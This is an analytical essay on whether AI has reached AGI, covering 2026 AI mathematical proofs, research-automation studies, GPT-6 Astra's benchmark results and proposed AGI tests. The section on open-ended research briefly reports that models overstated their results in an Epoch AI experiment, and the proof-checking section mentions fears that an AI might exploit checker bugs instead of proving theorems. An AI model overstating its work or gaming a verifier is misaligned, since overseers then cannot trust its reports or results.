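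MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates the problem with the history of astronomy. Kepler's laws could predict where the planets would appear in the sky, but Newton's also covered cannonballs and tides. Mullainathan thinks that models can't yet infer such general laws from sparse data. He suggests judging scientific AI by how simple its theories are and how much they explain, as well as by how accurate its predictions are.

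The experiment is limited evidence about the Einstein test. The model was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and was trained only to predict the next position. Its training data included no physics books, it had no way to run calculations, and nobody asked it to state a law. An Einstein-test candidate should have both physics books and measurements, but GPT-1900 had plenty of books and almost no measurements.

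The failure may also come from how the researchers set up the model. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that Vafa and colleagues did not explain the failure, even though they had trained on as many as 20 billion tokens. It argues that a transformer's inductive biases, the built-in preferences that decide which of many possible patterns it learns, influence the kind of world model it forms. A model given a planet's whole history can extend the curve without learning anything about force. A model given only the last two positions has too little of the curve to extend, so it has to learn how the motion changes from one moment to the next, which is what a law of force describes. If a small change in the set-up can matter this much, the original failure is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

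### Prediction without theories

Shalyt and colleagues attribute the obstacle to how people choose to build and train AI. They observe that physics moved from predicting patterns, as the Maya did with eclipses, to laws such as Kepler's and then to theories based on principles. The best-known AI systems for science have moved in the opposite direction, from early programs that searched for explicit equations to recent successes, such as the weather model GraphCast, that predict very accurately without producing any explicit law.

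One drawback of a pure predictor is that it has no theory to overturn. After every explanation of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit within Newton's theory had failed, physicists could eventually ask which assumption to give up, but the developers of a pure predictor can only retrain it when it makes an error.

Shalyt and colleagues identify two further problems with language models. First, training rewards them for plausible answers that most people in a field would accept, but a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most of the field at first. A model trained on texts from 1911 would presumably explain Mercury's orbit by the undiscovered planet Vulcan. Second, the best physicists can sense which strange ideas are worth years of work, but they rarely write down how they decide, so models have little text from which to learn this skill. Jacob Andreas, another MIT computer scientist, also doubts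 that producing a statement like relativity is the hardest part, according to 网易.

Both problems look more like faults in training than limits on what a machine can do. Developers could reward a system for defending an unpopular hypothesis until the evidence goes against it, and a harness could keep it working on one idea for months. Shalyt and colleagues suggest pairing language models with algebra software, so that a system can propose a principle, work out its consequences exactly and discard it if they contradict each other. This might teach a model some of the judgement that physicists don't write down, although it couldn't tell from consistency alone which of two consistent theories describes the real world.

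They conclude that AI's creativity probably has no fundamental limit. Their evidence comes mostly from outside physics, and includes an OpenAI model that combined techniques from two fields to disprove a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

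## The mathematical results of 2026 as evidence of discovery

From the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 to the end of November, AI systems solved or helped to solve several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, so the results amount to an informal version of the prospective test that Benrimoh and colleagues proposed. It was informal because no committee chose the problems or set a deadline, and nobody outside the companies controlled what the systems could read or who helped them.

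An AI could appear to solve an open problem by recalling a solution from a forgotten paper in its training data. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Erdős left behind. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people had solved some of these years earlier. Such recall is hardly possible for a problem as closely watched as the Riemann hypothesis, where the bigger worry is that a person supplied the decisive idea.

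### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. One form of it limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The estimate for the primes below a trillion is 37,607,950,281 and the true number is 37,607,912,018, a difference of 38,263. If the hypothesis holds, the difference at a trillion can't exceed about 1.1 million. For larger numbers, the limit grows only slightly faster than their square root, and it applies even where there are far too many primes to count.

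Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge was combining two different ideas in a "toy setting", a simplified problem, and guided Claude to the real situation that resembled it. He writes that many of the surprising steps after that were Claude's, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

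His main example concerns multiplicity. The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The polynomial (x − 3)<sup>2</sup> has a zero of multiplicity two at 3, because both it and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are zero there. Stepanov's argument depends on zeros like this, but whole numbers have no derivative. The toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift would imitate one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested that for a sum of length X the chain should have √X lifts, so a sum of length one million would need 1,000. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians.

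The work also built on a rival's AI. Alpöge's timeline covers less than six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI released a related argument, to 16 November.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) that an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide the whole process. But Einstein relied on Marcel Grossmann for the geometry of general relativity, so needing help can't disqualify a discoverer. The kind of help matters more. Grossmann supplied technique, while Einstein decided what sort of theory to look for. Alpöge says that he chose the direction and that Claude supplied most of the technique, along with some ideas he hadn't expected. That puts Alpöge closer to Einstein's role, but the only evidence is his own account, and he works for the company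 that makes Claude.

An earlier attempt gives a rough idea of what Claude could do with less guidance. In August, Anthropic reported that someone had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a different new result, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Between August and November the guidance changed, OpenAI published its argument, and Anthropic may have improved the model, so comparing the two attempts can't show how much Alpöge contributed. A better experiment would give the same problem, without his toy setting, to a copy of the November model that had not trained on the finished proof.

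The choice of problem makes the result stronger evidence. Developers who try thousands of problems will find some that happen to suit their systems, but people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of very capable AI, a point Mowshowitz quotes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still didn't expect a solution until 2035.

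### Checking a proof that nobody had read

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. The proof is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written.

A computer can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, such as a version of the Riemann Hypothesis defined so that it is trivially true. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out within a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled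 the code, and several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Individual mathematicians looked for other loopholes. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies to check whether anyone had altered the library. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

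Proof checkers could contain mistakes. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in checkers that year, and that some people feared an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had never seen an AI try this unless asked to. His own checker, which accepted the Riemann proof, comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept false proofs.

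All this establishes that the hypothesis is true, but doesn't explain why. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide that derives the hypothesis from a single inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further claims. The guide doesn't prove any of these claims outright.

Marcus cited a length of 250,000 pages as a sign that the proof was inelegant. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and said the text has about 60,000 pages. A Lean version of 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also checked, appeared on 25 November. It is less than half a percent of the length of the original, so the first version's length mostly reflects how quickly Alpöge and Claude put it together.

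### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over its origins

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they did about 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century without a break.

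OpenAI's staff chose the problem and set up the agents, which could draw on decades of published research. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human work came before it. Almost any human discovery builds on earlier work too, but in this case there is also a dispute about work that was not yet public.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Alpöge. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

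If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan that people had devised. That would still be an extraordinary technical feat, but weak evidence that AI can devise such a plan. Even a rumour that two specialists were close to a proof of blow-up could have helped. Experts had disagreed about whether fluids can blow up, so a team that heard the rumour would know which of two opposite statements to work on. Under the protocol of Benrimoh and colleagues, the testers would know everything the system had received. No such record is public in this case, so the dispute remains unresolved.

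Williams reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result on 20 November. In their proof, the fluid blows up with no outside force. Zero counts as a smooth force, so their result also settles the version OpenAI solved, but OpenAI's proof doesn't settle the unforced version. Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI.

### How many problems fell

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had tried, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems tried. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to judge how much people helped with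 the rest.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December, during the wave of AI results. This is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the previous record for a single year was four.

The figures don't support the sceptical explanation that AI got these results because computers are good at finding counterexamples. A computer can disprove a claim about all numbers by trying billions of them until one breaks it. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release the share was 21%.

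A counterexample can also take great ingenuity. The Erdős problem that AI solved in May is to find how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and the AI showed that some arrangements have more pairs than that. No computer could have found this by trying arrangements one at a time, because the claim concerns arbitrarily large numbers of points. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites this problem as one on which AI made a significant contribution autonomously, so it may be better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a machine can do alone.

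In late November, AI systems proved two major results in theoretical computer science. The first was that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. Lance Fortnow (November 2026) called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. The second was that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger, is 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, according to Andreas Maier (November 2026).

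Shalyt and colleagues worry that training rewards models for answers most people in a field would accept. The exponent result bears on this worry because a model that only repeated expert opinion would have kept trying to prove that the exponent was 2. However, a program can confirm an unpopular answer in mathematics within hours, while testing an unpopular theory in physics may take years if it requires observing an eclipse.

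### Whether a solution needs a new concept

Twenty-five Fields Medallists issued a declaration in September, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of conceptual understanding. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights.

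This connection may not hold for machines, just as a high score on the bar exam may not show that a machine can do a lawyer's other work. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or crediting earlier work, and that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians develop them. But they don't say that the AI proofs lack ideas.

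Some people who have looked at the proofs are impressed by the ideas. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". The AI found new uses for an existing trick, which is how Sauer thinks most mathematicians make progress. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the "clever new ideas" in the October papers once they understood them.

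A clever proof can settle a question without introducing a new concept. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic operations and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois explained which equations do have such a formula by studying the symmetries among their solutions. His approach became group theory, which physicists now use to classify particles. The 2026 proofs clearly settle questions, as Abel's did, but nobody can yet say whether any of them contains an idea like Galois's.

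In some of the best mathematics, almost all the creative work is in developing the concepts. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a theorem that Bessis ranks second among all his results, although its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. A test that supplied the preliminaries and required only the proof would leave out most of the creative work.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so the Riemann result doesn't count as one. That may be a good account of what mathematicians want, but it is a poor test of a machine, because if Rubinstein completes his guide next year, the result will become a proof on their definition without any change in what Claude did. People also accept some human proofs that no individual can fully understand.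 In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages and decades of work.

Human experts can understand some AI proofs. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It states that the error in estimating the number of primes up to x grows no faster than some fixed power of x below 1, such as x<sup>0.99</sup>. The full hypothesis lowers that power to about 0.5. Experts had understood the proof within two weeks, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

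There is much less evidence that AI can pose important problems, which Hassabis also requires. People posed all the famous problems that were solved in 2026, some of them more than a century ago. A long proof requires thinking of intermediate claims worth proving, and Claude's suggestion about the chain of theta lifts was a conjecture of this kind. Its unrequested result in August went a little further, because Claude recognised that something it had not set out to find was worth writing up. But neither is comparable to Riemann's hypothesis, which occupied other mathematicians for 167 years.

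### Failures in open-ended research

Models have done much worse when they had to develop a new method themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had cut the cost of training by 20%, for example, theirs would have cut it by 3% and 0.4%. The models' reports also overstated their results.

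Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they had prior information about the human method. Such leakage would invalidate an Einstein test.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who ran the original studies rejected both results.

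The lack of a proof checker may partly explain the contrast. An agent can discard a bad proof as soon as Lean rejects it, but no program can confirm that a paper's research question is good or its conclusion is right. This explanation fits the study by Kirgis and colleagues better than Epoch's, in which the models could measure how well each method worked. Experiments in Epoch's study cost money and took time, however, so the models couldn't test ideas as freely as they can in mathematics.

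The number of attempts is also very different. OpenAI's model got a result on about 9% of the problems it tried, and those are the ones the public hears about. A system with the same success rate on research projects would fail all three of the tasks in these two studies about 75% of the time. For the Riemann proof, Anthropic also used an internal version of Claude that may be considerably stronger than the models that Epoch and Kirgis et al. tested. The failures are therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2026, but they don't show that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would fail too.

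### Physics and biology

No AI is known to have made a conceptual discovery in physics or biology comparable to the mathematical results. Shalyt and colleagues noted in July that no AI had produced a new principle of physics, and none seems to have appeared since. In biology the best-known success is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately. Biologists use those predictions constantly, but AlphaFold did not give them a new theory of why proteins fold as they do. The AI hypothesis about how bacteria exchange genes comes closer to a conceptual discovery because it is an explanation, though a narrow one.

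Success in mathematics may not carry over to physics. A mathematician can work out everything from agreed axioms, while a physicist has to decide which observations matter and which assumptions to give up. The proofs don't weaken Zahavy's argument that language models can't make such decisions without some experience of a physical world.

The Riemann proof also fits poorly with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's standard of simple theories that explain a lot. A mathematical proof can be valuable at any length, but a theory of gravity with 17 million lines of special cases would explain very little.

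### A strict and a lenient reading

On a lenient reading, a system meets the discovery criterion if it finds something important that nobody knew and that it couldn't have recalled. AI met this standard in 2026. The Erdős result alone would probably be enough, and AI solved too many other problems for luck to be a plausible explanation. Someone who doubts every claim about autonomy could say that only teams of people and machines have met the standard, but would have to explain what people contributed to every one of the hundreds of October results, which took three hours of computing each.

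Read strictly, the Einstein test requires a system to choose a question that others had overlooked and answer it with a new concept, without expert guidance, as Einstein did. Nothing published by December 2026 meets that standard. The Riemann proof answered a question from 1859, and Alpöge chose the approach. The Navier–Stokes agents also worked on a famous problem, and the origin of their method is disputed. In Epoch's experiment, models did far worse than people when they had to devise a new method.

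The strict verdict could change without any new result from AI. Galois's main paper on equations did not appear in print until 1846, 14 years after his death, and mathematicians have had the Riemann proof for only two weeks. If they find a concept in it that Claude introduced and start using it on problems unrelated to prime numbers, a strict reader would have to concede that at least that part of the criterion has been met.

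## GPT-6 Astra compared with the proposed tests

Two executives linked the arrival of AGI to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, five days before publishing its Navier–Stokes proof. Astra's main selling point is that it can operate a computer as a person does, moving between spreadsheets, browsers and engineering programs without a special connection to each one.

### What Brockman and Huang said

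Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about the time of the launch, and added, "I think it might be about this model". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". He left users to decide for themselves.

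Brockman was vaguer in an interview he recorded before the launch, published as Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, and that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but Brockman said it "hasn't played out like that at all".

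Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on Sunday 6 September, "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he congratulated OpenAI, noted that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and promised 400,000 more. Nvidia sold chips to OpenAI and also owned part of it, having invested $30 billion that February.

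Neither man named a test. The Next Web reports that Brockman used one of OpenAI's descriptions of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, pointed out in Information Age that this description has the usual gaps.

Huang had tied an earlier claim of AGI to a more definite criterion. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved (Fortune, 2026). Fridman's criterion resembles Suleyman's money-making test with a much higher target. But Huang didn't name a company that had met it. According to TechSpot, he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and imagined what such agents might do next.

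Even modest versions of this test can be hard for an AI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that an AI running a small San Francisco shop on its own fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop can't show what every AI would do, and new human owners often lose money too.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

A few years earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

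The companies therefore needed something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's charter. A 2023 agreement, first reported in December 2024, defined AGI as the point when OpenAI had systems that could earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Because the systems had to be able to earn these profits, but not to have earned them already, someone might still have had to judge a forecast of their earnings.

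In October 2025 the companies changed the judge. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. OpenAI (2025) set out what would follow if the panel agreed:

- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030.

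Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Having an independent panel judge whether AGI had been reached made this an operational test, although OpenAI's announcement didn't give the definition that the panel would apply.

The test lasted six months, until Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in April 2026 that OpenAI would keep making payments until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied. Huxiu reported that when a reporter asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

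As a result, Brockman could talk about an AGI era without anyone having to check whether it had begun. OpenAI still had a financial interest in the claim. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the AGI Society found

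On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published a comparison of Astra's known abilities with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, including the imitation game, the coffee test and Nilsson's employment test. The society started from the premise that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

The AGI Society had no imitation game result for Astra and relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It did the same for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it.

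An earlier model's Turing test result may not apply to Astra, because success in the San Diego experiments depended much more on the prompt than on general ability. Astra could probably pass a five-minute test with the right instructions, but no one seems to have tested this.

On work, the AGI Society cites scores that OpenAI reported, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, adds that the OSWorld figure comes from a subset of the tasks and that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for OpenAI's previous model. These scores show that Astra can use office software, as a remote worker must, but not that it could hold a job. Epoch AI later gave Astra samples of its own employees' work and would not have accepted any of the results without revision.

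Astra also becomes much less reliable as tasks get longer. Huxiu reports that it can work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. An employer who wanted 80% reliability on each task would have to divide a seven-hour day into six tasks. If the results were independent, Astra would complete all six on about one day in four.

The evidence on discovery is hard to attribute to Astra alone. The Navier–Stokes proof appeared within days of the two executives' statements. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model found the proof and Astra then formalised it, rewriting the argument in a language that a computer can check. The AGI Society concludes that abilities demonstrated by several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

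Formalising a long proof is difficult, but someone else has already had the ideas, so it would be a mistake to credit Astra with the whole result. The same mistake could make any large AI company appear to have AGI. A company might have one system that can hold a conversation, another that can do the accounts and a third that can prove theorems, without having any single system that can do all three.

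There is less evidence of discoveries by Astra itself. Axios reports that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. It also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, but the people who wrote those problems already know the answers. Astra cannot take the retrospective Einstein test, because its training data include modern physics.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

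The strongest direct evidence for Astra's generality comes from ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs this benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The benchmark therefore tests how quickly a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows.

The system plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. It has to explore, work out how each game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require only basic ideas such as objects and space, so factual knowledge helps little. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of them. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. This is a fairly demanding standard because it excludes everyone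 who gave up.

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". Both harnesses used the same model and the same private games, but they differed in what the model could retain.

A language model doesn't automatically retain anything from earlier requests, so the harness has to send it whatever it needs with each new one. With the standard harness, Astra could write notes and get them back later, but it lost the rest of its reasoning. The adapter used OpenAI's features to preserve that hidden reasoning between requests, and compressed it when it grew too long. For example, Astra might work out on the tenth move that touching a blue tile reverses the controls. If it doesn't write this down, it has to discover the rule again under the standard harness, but with the adapter it can carry on from where it was.

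ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different settings, but the gap is just as clear within each row. Effort hardly affected the score with the adapter but affected it heavily without the adapter, where the model oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

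The higher score seems more relevant to what Astra can do, while the lower one is more relevant to whether it is far ahead of its rivals. The people who played the games could remember what they had just been thinking, so the adapter puts Astra in a position closer to theirs. However, ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, for example when handing a project over to a colleague. But a person who forgot everything they hadn't written down would also struggle with these games, and we wouldn't conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

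In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers and benchmark creators object that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. This may be true of other benchmarks, but it describes the adapter poorly, because the adapter changed what Astra retained and gave it no hints about the games. A more elaborate harness can still help. Franzen notes that Nvidia reported in August that its own system had scored 100% on the public games.

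With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. ARC Prize was also struck by Astra's notes, in which the model invented a compact algebra for each game. One line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", recorded a sequence of three changes to two mechanisms. Huxiu points out that Astra discards these notations after use, so it doesn't build up knowledge from one game to the next as a person would.

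ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of ordinary life lacks. A manager who asks for "a better report" may not know what would make it better, and may change their mind after seeing a draft. ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether Astra could handle such a request.

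### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

A varied list of tasks is one response to the limits of any single test. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose ten tasks for a bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. They regard success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing accurate short biographies, learning an unfamiliar video game, and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Another is converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three far harder tasks are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

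When Marcus and Brundage announced the bet on Marcus's newsletter, readers objected that hardly any human could do these last three tasks. The eight-out-of-ten rule only partly solves this problem, because a system that can fail only two tasks must still succeed at one or more of the three. An AI that matched a capable office worker at everything would score seven and not pass.

Another reader noticed that the bet doesn't say how often a system must succeed. If an AI invents a court case in nine legal briefs out of ten, its supporters could submit only the tenth. A program's length is also a poor guide to how hard it is to write, because 10,000 lines of a compiler are much harder than 10,000 lines of a simple website.

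Marcus wrote in a response to Astra, reposted as *On Progress Toward AGI*, that no AI was known to have succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer, and the formalised Navier–Stokes proof fits that guess. The proof is at least progress on the mathematical task, though it doesn't show that Astra could formalise whatever proof it was given. ARC-AGI-3 is likewise only partial evidence for the video-game task, because its games are much simpler than commercial ones.

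### A battery of human ability tests

*A Definition of AGI* proposes measuring the abilities that lie behind such tasks. It draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists have developed from decades of test results. The theory identifies broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, and divides each into narrower ones. Testers give an AI versions of the tests psychologists give people and combine the results into an "AGI Score", on which 100% means that the system matches a well-educated adult.

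The battery gives equal weight to ten broad abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Astra seems to have no published score.

The argument for testing abilities separately is that a system can do well at a task by compensating for an ability it lacks. An AI with no lasting memory might manage a project by rereading a file of notes every morning. It would produce good work until the file became too long, and a test that measured only the work would not reveal the weakness.

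Brockman takes the opposite view in the Stratechery interview. He thinks it is a detail whether a system stores its memories in the model itself or on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn from you and adapt to what you need. He found it remarkable how far models had got just by writing things down.

Ng's call-centre assignment would help settle this disagreement. A system that can use its notes to apply Tuesday's correction to a different problem on Wednesday has learned in the sense an employer cares about. If it can use the correction only when the same problem comes back, the notes are masking a real gap in its ability to learn.

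A total score can also hide such a gap. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for long-term memory would score 90% but might be unable to learn a colleague's name. The separate results are therefore more useful than the total, and a pass condition should set a minimum for each ability.

### Who accepts the claim

People who accept the claim often have a modest idea of AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes four stages, of which Astra has reached only the first, "competent" AGI. A system at this stage can carry out connected tasks over several days, but only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester published this description before Astra existed, so it wasn't written to fit the model. But a system confined to one domain isn't general, and one that needs close supervision doesn't meet the requirement in OpenAI's charter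 that AGI be "highly autonomous".

Blaise Agüera y Arcas sets the bar even lower, and thinks the first AGI appeared several years before Astra. He argues, as Musser reports, that predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world, so a machine that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Brain damage can take away a person's language while leaving their ability at mathematics or chess intact, but he says language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. This is a good argument that the models' abilities are broad, but it doesn't show that they match people's.

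### Who rejects it

Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* in April that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all humans at others. Walsh makes the same point about Astra and is confident that someone could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This is a fair test and easy to run, but he gave no example, so his claim is still a prediction.

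Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. His first point is an odd objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, since matching a leading researcher would be more than enough.

Johnson rejects the claim because there is no stable definition to judge it against. But if she is right, nobody can show that Astra falls short either, so her argument supports withholding judgement. Huxiu goes further, arguing that the disagreement itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, because a machine that had crossed the threshold would have ended the argument. This assumes that everyone is arguing about the same threshold, but Agüera y Arcas and Marcus could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

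### Whether critics keep raising the bar

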